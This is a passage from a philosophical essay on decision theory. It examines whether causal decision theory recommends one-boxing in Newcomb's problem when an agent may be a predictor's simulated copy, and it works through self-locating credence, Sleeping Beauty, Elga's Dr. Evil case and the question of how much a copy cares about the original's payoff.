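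A causal agent could avoid the purchase in other ways. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that it could use several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. It would then refuse to buy the boxes but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* appeals to risk aversion in a similar case with a safe third option. The money-extraction argument therefore counts heavily against the simplest form of CDT and much less against forms that require a stable choice.

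Schwarz finds another case, devised by Dmitri Gallow, more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a $100 debt in the one before. If the agent holds A and expects to keep it, then B contains $100 and swapping nets $40. If it expects to swap, then A contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping still nets $40. A CDT agent therefore pays, and if the predictor is infallible it ends up $60 poorer. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Swapping is a stable choice here, so indecision does not avoid the problem. Schwarz replies that the set-up disfavours causal agents, because the predictor has put a debt in the box they take first and nothing in the box an evidential agent takes.

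### Whether the failure counts against a theory

Causal theorists have long given a similar answer to the question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

James Joyce developed the reply in 1999, in a passage Arbital quotes at length, using the characters Irene, who refused the $1,000 and is rich, and Rachel, who took it and is not. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the refusing type, but when she wishes she were like Irene, Joyce writes, "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Taking the $1,000 was the best Rachel could do given what was in her bank account, though she could still have had good reason to make herself a refuser before the prediction.

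Yudkowsky thinks that this excuse is available only when a problem is unfair, and he accepts that some are. In one example, a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. It reads your thoughts, so choosing the right box for any other reason won't save her. An agent that maximises expected utility would rewrite itself to alphabetise for this choice, which is no criticism of maximising expected utility. He therefore treats wanting a different decision rule as a sign of irrationality only when the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, including a person who always picks the first option in alphabetical order.

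Causal theorists can reject Yudkowsky's condition because it counts a reliable forecast of the decision as part of what the agent decides, which two-boxers deny. According to Arbital, each decision theory has its own class of problems that count as fair. For CDT, these are problems in which the results depend on the agent's physical act and not on anyone's forecast of it, and no other agent does better on them than a CDT agent. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the predictor has no prejudice against causal reasoning as such, but not that Rachel had the same options as Irene.

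The argument that a CDT agent wastes money is harder to answer. In another of Arbital's examples, a CDT agent expecting the predictor pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the thousand behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it pays another $100 to do so. Yudkowsky presents the causal theorist's answer to such charges. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change. The causal agent prefers more money throughout, and binds itself because it can influence the predictor at the earlier time but not at the later one. Yudkowsky objects that people who decide on one box at the last minute get the same million as people who bound themselves in advance, so a different way of deciding would achieve the same result for free. A causal agent has to pay for binding because it cannot decide that way at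 the last minute.

David Gauthier argued in 1989 that in problems like Newcomb's we should evaluate plans rather than separate decisions. Soares and Fallenstein credit him and Christopher Meacham with versions of the idea that an agent should follow the policy that is best overall. An agent that keeps to the plan it would have committed to earlier does not need anyone else to hold it to that plan. A causal agent that reasons this way takes one box, because it would have committed to doing so before the scan.

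Schwarz accepts that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But he understands commitment as binding, which makes the later self an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. On that understanding, the value of binding has no bearing on what an agent should choose if it is still free. Gauthier and Meacham go further and propose that an unbound agent should act as though it were bound.

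Anyone who bases a decision on an imagined earlier commitment must also say when that commitment takes place. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this problem for a version of CDT in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans it on Friday, and on Saturday it chooses whether to take one box or both. Its first decision came before the scan, so it should take one box. If it had not had to decide about the peppermint, its first decision would have been Saturday's, and it should take both. An agent could avoid this by imagining a commitment made before every scan, including scans made before the agent existed, but such a commitment could not have caused anything. Defenders of FDT claim to avoid the problem by allowing things to depend on a choice without being caused by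 it.

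## At the moment of choice: an agent that may be the copy

Plain CDT recommends taking both boxes because the agent is certain that the predictor has already filled them. An agent facing a predictor that runs copies should not be certain of this, because if it is the copy, the predictor will fill the boxes only after seeing what the copy chooses. *Simulation-aware CDT* is CDT applied by an agent that gives some credence to being the copy. Like plain CDT, it considers only what a choice might cause, so it does not need the non-causal dependence that FDT relies on.

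Several people reached this idea independently. Aaronson described it on his blog in November 2005. Neal published it the following year in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, where he mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote about it about twenty years earlier. The name comes from a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who had not found the earlier versions.

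### What each instance can cause

The predictor tells the copy that the forecast is already made, but it waits for the copy to choose before deciding whether to fill the real opaque box. The original chooses last. Only the copy's choice therefore causes the forecast, and neither choice affects the other.

The theory also assumes that the copy wants the original to get the money. A commenter pointed out to Aaronson that in a simulated world the predictor could wait for the choice and then decide what the boxes held. Aaronson replied that the agent's goal, even inside a simulation, is to maximise the earnings of the person outside, where boxes obey ordinary physical laws. Neal suggested in 2006 that the copy might sympathise with the original, or that the agent might have meant to give the money to charity anyway, in which case it would not matter who collected it. The forum post concedes that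 the theory may fail at this assumption. An agent that would not care about the original if it were the copy should decide as though it were certainly the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

With the assumption in place, Neal tabulates what the original receives in each of the four situations the agent might be in:

| | Agent is the original; copy took one box | Agent is the original; copy took both | Agent is the copy; original will take one box | Agent is the copy; original will take both |
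|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is better if the agent is the original and taking one is better if it is the copy, so the argument from dominance no longer works. The agent has to use its *self-locating credence*, the probability it gives to being a particular instance. If r is its credence that it is the copy, the causal advantage of taking one box is

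r · M − (1 − r) · K.

This is positive when r · M > (1 − r) · K, or

r > K/(M + K) = 1/1001.

The threshold is low because the copy can gain a thousand times as much for the original as the original can lose by leaving the smaller box. Neal sets r at 1/2, since nothing the agent knows favours either possibility and its choice is no evidence about which instance it is. One box is then better by $499,500, a figure that also appears in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

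The advantage of taking one box does not depend on what the agent expects the other instance to do. The forum post assumes even odds that the other instance takes one box, which makes taking one box worth $750,250 and taking both worth $250,750. If the agent is instead sure that the other instance will take one box, the values are $1,000,000 and $500,500, so the difference is still $499,500. Even an agent that expects to take both boxes, and so expects the other instance to do the same, would expect to do better by taking one. Taking one box is therefore the only ratifiable act for simulation-aware CDT, whereas for plain CDT it was taking both.

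One-boxing was better by $999,000 before the scan, but by only $499,500 at the moment of choice. Neal explains that two instances face the choice and each calculates the effect of its own act, so the total benefit if both take one box is still $999,000.

### When the number of copies is uncertain

An agent that knows the predictor runs exactly one copy can easily settle on a credence of r = 1/2. Choosing a credence is harder when the predictor might not run a copy. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor that tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, it runs no copy and fills the opaque box with probability 0.5. On tails, it runs one copy and fills the box if and only if the copy takes one box. The opaque box therefore contains the million with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Before the toss, the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000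 and that of two-boxing is $251,000.

An agent facing the boxes must ask how likely it is that the coin landed tails and that the agent is the copy. This question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

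*Halfing* assigns heads a credence of 1/2. She knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. *Thirding* assigns heads 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. In general, thirding weights each possible world by the number of instances in it, and halfing does not. Both rules then divide the credence in a world equally among its instances.

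In the 75% case, the halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it between the copy and the original, so r = 1/4. The thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three possible positions, namely the original after heads, the original after tails and the copy after tails, so r = 1/3. The causal calculations are:

| | r | Advantage of one box at the moment of choice | Multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
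| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | $373,875 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $499,000 |

Both rules favour one box by a wide margin. The last column multiplies the advantage by the expected number of instances, which is 1.5 because the coin gives even odds of one instance or two. For the thirder, the product equals the advantage calculated before the toss. The thirder's credence in being the copy is the expected number of copies divided by the expected number of instances, 0.5/1.5, and its credence in being the original is 1/1.5. Multiplying by 1.5 therefore leaves 0.5 · M − K. This is the advantage before the toss because the choice determines the contents of the box half the time, and one-boxing always costs the original a thousand.

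The halfer's product is too small, and for some predictors this changes the recommendation. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability 0.15% and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes it right 50.075% of the time. Judged in advance, one-boxing is better by 0.0015 · M − K, or $500, and the thirder agrees that it is better. The halfer's credence in being the copy is only 0.075%, which is below 1/1001, so a causal halfer takes both boxes and thinks it gains $249, though before the problem began it would have wanted to commit to taking one. A causal thirder switches to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, the same threshold as in Lewis's calculation, so it never regrets its own policy in this family of cases.

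Neal regards the case for thirding in Sleeping Beauty as conclusive. One of his arguments uses a bet, offered at every waking, that pays $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Accepting every time earns $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. A thirder values each bet at about 33 cents and accepts. A halfer who evaluates the bets one at a time expects to lose 50 cents on each and refuses. As in the predictor case, multiplying the thirder's value per bet by the average number of wakings, 1.5, gives the average gain of 50 cents. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for exact copies, by Piccione and Rubinstein.

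A predictor can also be 75% accurate without any dispute over credences. Suppose it always runs one perfect copy, but an assistant fills the box wrongly a quarter of the time. There are always two instances, so r = 1/2 by either rule. If the agent is the copy, taking one box raises the probability that the box is full from 0.25 to 0.75, which is worth $500,000. The advantage of taking one box at the moment of choice is $249,500, and the advantages for the two instances again add up to $499,000. The value each instance puts on its own choice therefore depends on how the errors arise, even though the comparison in advance is the same.

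### Rewriting the rule after the scan

If an agent might be the copy when it faces the boxes, it might also be the copy earlier, when it decides whether to rewrite itself. In Arbital's example, the agent was certain that it was the original when it rewrote itself at seven, and it still chose to take both boxes if the scan had taken place at six.

Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the copy from its six o'clock state through a simulated morning. At a simulated seven o'clock, the copy gets the same opportunity to rewrite itself. While the agent is deciding on a new rule, it cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Adopting a rule that takes one box after an early scan will cause the predictor to fill the box if the agent is the copy, and will cost a thousand if it is the original. The comparison is again between r · M and (1 − r) · K, so CDT recommends the one-boxing rule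 whenever r exceeds 1/1001. CDT recommends one-boxing for an eight o'clock scan anyway, because the rewrite happens before the scan. The resulting agent therefore takes one box whether the scan comes before or after seven o'clock.

This requires the copy to go through the rewriting. A predictor has good reason to simulate the rewriting, since it determines what the original will do. But the predictor might instead work out the result without running the agent's deliberation, for example by proving something about the agent's program. An agent that knew the predictor worked this way would be sure at seven that it was the original, and it would keep the exception for early scans.

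The stakes affect how much credence is enough. In Soares and Fallenstein's case of retro blackmail, the researcher who holds the agent's original code will release his virus only if he expects the agent to pay $100 million. If the agent is his test run, making itself refuse prevents the release and saves the original at least $100 million. If it is the original and he releases the virus anyway, refusing costs $150 million instead of $100 million. Even if the agent is sure that the original will face a released virus, rewriting itself is better when

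r · $100 million > (1 − r) · $50 million,

or r > 1/3. At r = 1/2 it gains at least $25 million on average. A causal agent that would have paid $49 million to prevent the change now has reason to welcome it, provided that it believes the researcher tests its behaviour by running it.

### Evidence that one is the original

Aaronson imagines someone pinching himself to prove that he is real, but points out that the copy would do the same. Evidence that he is real helps only if the original is more likely to have it than the copy. In his 2006 paper, Neal writes that if the imagined friend behind the opaque box is present and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. This makes sense if the predictor simulates the friend too, since the friend would then be no surer than the agent whether he was in the real room or the simulated one.

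Real simulations might have flaws. Suppose the copy notices something wrong with its surroundings 90% of the time and the original never does. A copy that notices a flaw knows it is the copy and takes one box. An agent that notices nothing should lower its credence in being the copy from 1/2 to 1/11, but taking one box is still better by $90,000 on average. If the agent starts from even odds, CDT would recommend both boxes only if the evidence favoured being the original by more than 1,000 to 1.

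If the copy could always tell that it was a copy, CDT would recommend that the copy take one box and the original take both, and the original would leave with $1,001,000. Neal points out that the predictor would then not be very accurate. So anyone who knows that a simulating predictor is nearly always right has reason to think that its copies usually cannot tell they are copies, at least if the people it simulates follow CDT.

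Neal sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no real money. In that case, nothing the agent does affects anyone's winnings, so the possibility doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison depends only on the ratio of the agent's credence that it is a copy with a real original to its credence that it is the original, and that ratio has to exceed 1/1000.

### If the copy is not conscious

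Neal's argument assumes functionalism about consciousness, under which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person's thinking is itself conscious. Some philosophers think that such a simulation could be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. An agent that holds this view and knows that it is conscious can conclude that it is not the simulation. Neal thinks the agent should then treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes, but he does not argue for this.

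Taking both boxes on the grounds that the copy would not be conscious requires high confidence. Let c be the agent's credence that the copy would be conscious. The problem then has the same form as the coin toss, with one instance of the agent if the copy is not conscious and two if it is. A thirder should take one box if c exceeds 0.1%, and a halfer should if c exceeds about 0.2%. At c = 1%, taking one box is better on average by about $8,900 for the thirder and $4,000 for the halfer. Few people who have thought about machine consciousness could honestly claim to be 99.8% sure that a perfect simulation of a human being would not be conscious.

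An agent that is sure its consciousness makes it the original will do badly. Its zombie copy goes through the same steps, produces the sentence "I am conscious, so I am the original", and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Before the scan, this agent would have paid to become a one-boxer, just as a plain CDT agent would, because the copy's behaviour determines the forecast whether or not the copy experiences anything. The objection therefore gives a causal agent a reason to take both boxes, but it also brings back the conflict between what CDT recommends before the scan and what it recommends afterwards.

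### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem stipulates that the agent knows the boxes are already full or empty when it chooses. An agent that might be the copy does not know this. Neal accepts that this could count as violating the problem's terms, but he says a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible, because only simulation could make a predictor so accurate. If we allow the case, CDT recommends taking one box. Either way, he argues, the intuitive appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor does not support EDT over CDT. He thinks CDT is right about both nearly perfect predictors and less accurate ones.

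His conclusion depends on his claim that high accuracy requires a conscious copy, which is doubtful for people who follow simple, settled rules. But the charge of changing the subject matters little for reflective consistency, because a predictor that runs a copy is possible, and we can ask what CDT recommends to an agent facing it, whatever we call the problem.

A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory which lets a decision affect an earlier forecast is no longer CDT. Neal replied in the comments that no backward causation is involved, because an agent that affects the forecast is acting before the predictor makes it. He recommended thinking of the original and the copy as two people making two decisions. It may seem odd that an agent doesn't know which of the two it is, but he compared the agent to someone who knows from family lore that they descend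 from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether it is too late to influence someone else's decision, and CDT handles such cases without difficulty.

### Identifying with a prediction that is not a copy

A commenter on Aaronson's post raised another difficulty. If his solution became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew the solution and agreed with it. It would fill the box for anyone who did, expecting them to take only that box, and they would then do better by taking both. This is a real limit, because simulation-aware CDT recommends one box only to an agent that thinks it might be a copy. If the agent knows that the predictor only looked up its opinions, r is zero and it takes both boxes. A competent predictor will foresee this and leave the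 box empty, so the agent would have done better to make itself an unconditional one-boxer before the predictor looked.

A thirder needs only a 0.1% credence that the predictor runs a copy to avoid this outcome. For an agent with a lower credence, Cooper and colleagues suggest a more radical step. Whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent that believes the prediction will match its own act should regard itself as possibly being the prediction, "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind", even if the predictor simulates nobody. An agent that gave this possibility a credence of 1/2 would take one box by the same calculation as before.

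The proposal makes CDT agree with the policy that is best in advance, but only if we judge policies by an evidential standard, as Cooper and colleagues do. They note that a causal standard gives a different result if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, since CDT then recommends two-boxing even in advance. A perfectly accurate gene test also produces a prediction that matches the agent's act, so an agent that identified with every such prediction would take one box in that case too.

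It is also hard to say what the agent would be uncertain about. A copy can wonder which instance it is and be wrong, but a gene test does not deliberate, so anyone wondering whether to take one box can rule out being the test. A causal theorist who wants to distinguish genes from copies should therefore identify only with processes that carry out the agent's own deliberation, and accept that this leaves out some accurate predictions.

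## Whose payoff the copy cares about

Simulation-aware CDT recommends taking one box only if the copy wants the original to get the money. The calculations so far assumed that it does, because they treated the copy as the same agent as the original. But an agent and its copy can be the same in at least three ways.

Two agents are *indistinguishable* if neither can tell which of the two it is. They *act alike* if their choices match, as they do when both run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. They have *shared concern* if each counts the other's good as its own. One of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, two motorists who always keep to the left act alike, but each knows which car is hers, and neither need care how the other's journey goes.

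When a predictor runs a copy, the three theories need different things in order to recommend one box:

| | Indistinguishable? | Act alike? | Shared concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-aware CDT | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| EDT | Not needed | Needed, as evidence | Not needed |
| FDT | Not needed | Needed, because both run the same function | Not needed |

Simulation-aware CDT doesn't need the two instances' choices to match, because the advantage of taking one box is the same whatever the other instance does. EDT can recommend one box even if the copy doesn't care about the original's payoff. Suppose an EDT agent gives even odds to being the copy and would not care about the original if it were. Then it cares only about the case where it is the original, and in that case taking one box is good evidence that the copy did too. With R = 0.99, the expected advantage of taking one box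 is half of $979,000, or $489,500.

### How much concern is enough

Let w be the weight the copy gives to a dollar for the original, compared with a dollar for itself. At w = 1 it cares about both equally, and at w = 0 it doesn't care about the original at all. Suppose that the predictor ends the simulation as soon as it has the copy's choice, so the copy gets nothing for itself either way. The copy then values the original's extra million at w · M, so one box is better when

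r · w · M > (1 − r) · K.

At r = 1/2 this requires w > K/M = 0.001. The copy cares enough if it would give up a dollar of its own to get the original $1,000. A copy that knew it was the copy would take one box for any w above zero, but an agent that doesn't know has to allow for the possibility that it is the original and would lose $1,000 by taking one box. The threshold for w rises as the agent's credence in being the copy falls, to 0.01 at r = 1/11 and 1 at r = 1/1001.

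The threshold is low only because the opaque box is worth so much more than the transparent one. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, the test run's refusal saves only twice as much as the original's refusal costs, so at r = 1/2 the agent would make itself refuse only if w were above 1/2.

At w = 0, simulation-aware CDT again recommends taking both boxes, by a margin of (1 − r) · K, or $500 at even odds. The copy reasons the same way, so the opaque box is empty and the original leaves with $1,000. Before the scan, the agent would have paid up to $999,000 to avoid this. It still has the same conflict as under plain CDT, even though it knows it may be a simulation. At higher values of w, the agent's preferences remove the conflict, but CDT does not specify what those preferences should be.

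Some treatments assume the preference. Cooper and colleagues assign a single utility to each outcome of the whole problem, and every instance judges its acts by that utility, which amounts to setting w = 1. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* suggests that anyone designing such an agent would want its simulated instances to work for the real one. This assumption is natural for a program that trades on its owner's behalf, since a copy still wants money in the same owner's account, but much less natural for an agent that wants the money for itself.

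The predictor's treatment of the copy also matters. Suppose the predictor keeps the simulation running after the copy chooses, and the copy values simulated money as much as the original values real money. If the contents of the simulated opaque box don't depend on the choice, the copy gets an extra simulated $1,000 by taking both boxes, and the threshold at r = 1/2 doubles to w = 0.002. If the predictor instead fills the simulated box only when the copy takes one box, the copy has a selfish reason to take one box, and doing so is better by $499,000 even at w = 0.

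Derek Parfit's work on personal identity offers a reason for the copy to care about the original's payoff. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories, intentions and character, and not identity. In one of his cases, a machine scans a traveller and builds a replica of him on Mars but leaves him alive on Earth, where he learns that he will die within days. Parfit thought the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will carry on his life. A copy whose simulation is about to end is in a similar position, because the original shares all its memories up to the scan and will live on.

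Someone who thinks identity itself matters can reply that the original is now a different person, to whom the copy owes nothing special. But Parfit's argument needs to persuade the copy only slightly, since at even odds a weight of 0.1% on the original's payoff is enough. A copy that isn't persuaded at all may have odd or unattractive preferences, but acting on them involves no mistake in causal reasoning.

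### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The copy need not care about the original if the threat is to the copy itself. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes.

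If Dr. Evil is certain that he is not Dup, he can ignore the message. Elga argues that he should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being Dup, and so should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. If r is his credence that he is Dup, CDT recommends surrender when r times the badness of torture exceeds (1 − r) times the value of his plans. The weight w does not appear in this comparison because Dup would be saving himself.

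Elga's principle applies to predicaments that occur in the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. It doesn't require you to take seriously every story in which you are a deluded brain in a vat, because most such stories describe a different world from the one you think you are in. But Dr. Evil and Dup agree that their world contains one Dr. Evil and one duplicate, so the only question for each is which of them he is.

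Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil give him no reason to think he is the original, since a duplicate would have the same memories. He compares Dr. Evil to a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When the man wakes, having no memory of an earlier waking is no reason to think that it is one o'clock, since he would have no such memory at two o'clock either.

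This shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To show that the odds are even, Elga considers Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Let a be Al's credence on waking that he is Al. Since the coin is irrelevant to who he is, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1a, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − a). Elga claims that if Al learned that one of these two was true, without learning which, he should still give heads a probability of 10%:

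0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1.

The only solution is a = 1/2.

Elga supports the claim with a variant in which the researchers use the coin to decide who wakes. After heads they wake Al and leave the duplicate in a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Al knew beforehand that somebody would wake in exactly this state of mind, so Elga thinks that waking gives him no evidence about the coin. If Al were entitled to trust his memories, he could conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, but after tails the duplicate would wrongly conclude the same.

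Halfers and thirders can both accept Elga's principle, because it concerns only how to divide credence within one possible world. If an agent knows that the predictor runs exactly one copy, and the agent and the copy are indistinguishable, the principle supports r = 1/2.

### Objections to equal credence

Critics have called the coma step circular, and the equation shows why. The waking person should keep his credence in heads at 10% only if he would otherwise have thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Someone who started out 90% confident of being Al should raise his credence in heads to 50%. Elga argues for staying at 10% because waking provides no evidence about the coin, but a person who gives his memories some weight will deny this.

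Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises several objections to the principle. One draws on the view, held by some philosophers, that a person's evidence consists of what he knows. On this view, Al may have evidence that the duplicate lacks, even though everything seems the same to both. Weatherson does not think this refutes Elga, but he concludes that Elga's argument will not persuade philosophers who hold this view.

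Weatherson also describes a thousand duplicates in coloured cells. The colours change so gradually, from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, that each cell looks just like the next. If neighbours deserve equal credence, then all the duplicates do, even though a woman looking at a green wall can see that she isn't in the red cell. To fix this, he suggests counting two predicaments as alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same predicaments. The problem is worse with infinitely many duplicates, because Elga's principle then conflicts with a standard rule for adding probabilities. Equal credence makes the probability of being any particular duplicate zero, but the rule requires these probabilities to add up to one.

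Weatherson's main complaint is that Elga treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same definite probability, but Al has no comparable reason to settle on 1/2. The symmetry between him and the duplicate requires him to treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do this by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson thinks that Al's credence in heads also becomes a range when he wakes, because he learns that the coin's result is tied to a question on which he has no definite odds. He compares Al to someone who knows that her friend bet on a horse by rolling a die, and who then hears the friend celebrating. She now knows that the die matched the winning horse, and if she knows nothing about the horses, she may no longer be able to give each face a probability of exactly 1/6.

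Simulation-aware CDT is compatible with much of this, because it does not require r to be exactly 1/2. If r ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and w = 1, taking one box is better by at least $199,200 throughout the range. If the copy cares less about the original's payoff, taking one box is still better throughout as long as w exceeds 0.004. The theory has a problem only if the range extends almost to zero, or if the agent is allowed to trust its memories of being the original. In the second case, the agent takes both boxes, and so does the copy, because it has the same memories.

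### Acting alike without caring alike

In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a million only if the other turns down a thousand. Suppose the two players are runs of one deterministic program in identical rooms, and each wants money only for itself. They are indistinguishable and certain to act alike, but they have no shared concern.

A player that leaves the thousand loses K and causes the other to gain M, so CDT recommends leaving it only if w · M exceeds K, or w > 0.001. Each player may be unsure which of the two it is, but the credence r does not affect this condition, because either player's choice can cause only the other to get the million. At w = 0, both therefore take the thousand and end up with $1,000 each. Self-locating uncertainty helps CDT in Newcomb's problem only because the copy there has no payoff of its own and can choose for the original's benefit.

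EDT and FDT recommend leaving the thousand even at w = 0, since a player that does so can be sure that the other does too. Critics of CDT find this case more convincing than Newcomb's problem. A causal agent compares the $1,001,000 it would get by taking the thousand if the other player leaves it with the $1,000,000 it would get by leaving it too, but no run of the program could produce $1,001,000. A causal theorist can answer that the program is deterministic, so only one outcome was ever possible, and any deliberating agent has to consider acts it won't perform. The two sides disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when it considers those acts. CDT holds the other player's choice fixed, though the agent knows that this choice will match its own.

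The players' choices can match even if each player can tell which one it is. For example, if each room has a different number on its wall, their choices will still match as long as the program ignores the number.

Gary Drescher makes a similar point about two people. In a comment on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, he imagines playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma against Yudkowsky. At some level of abstraction they both carry out the same reasoning, so each can expect the other to cooperate if he does. But Drescher wants points for himself and not for Yudkowsky, and the shared reasoning has no such bias, so he is reluctant to identify himself with it. He prefers to think of himself as one particular person who can infer the other's choice from his own.

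### Self-centred preferences before and after the scan

A selfish agent that expects to be scanned wants its copy to take one box, because the original agent will then get a million. After the scan, the copy has the same preference and would express it in the same words: "I want the money to go to me." But "me" now refers to the copy, which will get no money whatever it does. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a forum post by Wei Dai, compares such preferences to a memory address stored in a computer. If you move the address to another machine, it points to different data.

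The same conflict can arise without a predictor. Another comment under Wei Dai's post describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two resulting people will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants him to choose the two units, since both people will be continuations of the egoist. But the chooser will also be an egoist, so he will take the one unit. The original egoist therefore has a reason to become some other kind of agent before he is copied.

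Dr. Evil has the opposite problem. If he learned of the Force's plan before it created Dup, and regarded any duplicate as somebody else, he would want to bind himself to ignore the message, because surrendering would make him give up his plans and save only Dup. Once he has read the message and thinks he may be Dup, he wants to surrender. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could instead protect himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race.

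An agent that could edit its own preferences would have an easier solution. Before the scan, it could replace "me" with a fixed description, such as "the person who walked into the predictor's office this morning". The copy would inherit the description and want the original to get the money, so w would be 1. With the same change, Dup would care only about what happened to the real Dr. Evil and would not surrender. Wei Dai lists this as one of three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent could instead care about its own perceptions, or begin by caring about everyone and stop caring about anyone who has not observed what it has observed. He regards both alternatives as reflectively inconsistent and expects a program that followed the second to rewrite its current values as a fixed description.

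The agent would have to make this change before the scan. After the scan, an agent with w = 0 and r = 1/2 expects to lose $500 by coming to care about the original. If it is the original, it gives up $1,000, and if it is the copy, the change benefits someone it does not yet care about. So if the predictor scanned the agent before the change, the copy will still be self-centred. This holds even if the predictor simulates a morning in which the copy gets the same chance to edit itself, because the copy has no reason to take that chance either.

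The agent would also have to decide which people its new preferences should cover. The egoist in the comment treats both future people as continuations of himself and wants each to count equally. Dr. Evil expects to continue only as the original, so he wants any duplicate to serve him and doesn't want to serve it in return. This difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the copy has nothing to lose, but it would matter whenever the predictor could harm or reward the copy.

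Wei Dai points out that humans are not born with a description of themselves that could serve as a fixed target. They also do not have to judge their values by those values alone. A person might decide that her mistake was becoming partial to herself in the first place, and try to undo it. If she undid it all the way back to her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai does not say whether people should freeze their values, undo them or leave them alone.

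An agent that edits its preferences in this way can keep following CDT, so the theory meets the definition of reflective consistency. But an agent that has to change its preferences before every scan isn't stable in any useful sense, so it is better to judge simulation-aware CDT together with a set of preferences than on its own.

Someone who can't edit her preferences may still be able to change where the money goes. Neal's idea of giving the money to charity can work even if she gives away only a small part. Suppose she wouldn't care about the original if she were the copy, but either way values a dollar given to a certain charity as much as ten cents of her own. Before the scan, she signs a binding pledge to give the charity 2% of whatever she wins. If she is the copy, taking one box gets the charity another $20,000, which is worth $2,000 to her. If she is the original, taking one box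 costs her the equivalent of $982. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, she takes one box, and the original keeps $980,000.

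## Evidential decision theory and the danger of counting a choice twice

An evidential agent takes one box without any such pledge, and it prefers one-boxing both before the scan and at the moment of choice. Its act is as good evidence about the forecast as its rule was, so it compares the same expected values both times.

The possibility that the agent is the copy does not change the value of either choice. Suppose the predictor runs one exact copy and never makes a mistake, and both instances want the original to have the money. If the agent is the original and takes one box, the copy has already done the same. If the agent is the copy and takes one box, the original will do the same. The original gets M in both cases, so taking one box is worth r · M + (1 − r) · M = M, whatever r is. By the same reasoning, taking two boxes is worth K.

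The credence starts to matter when the agent doesn't know how many instances there are. EDT can then fail the test, even though the agent still can't see into any box.

### One choice, two payments

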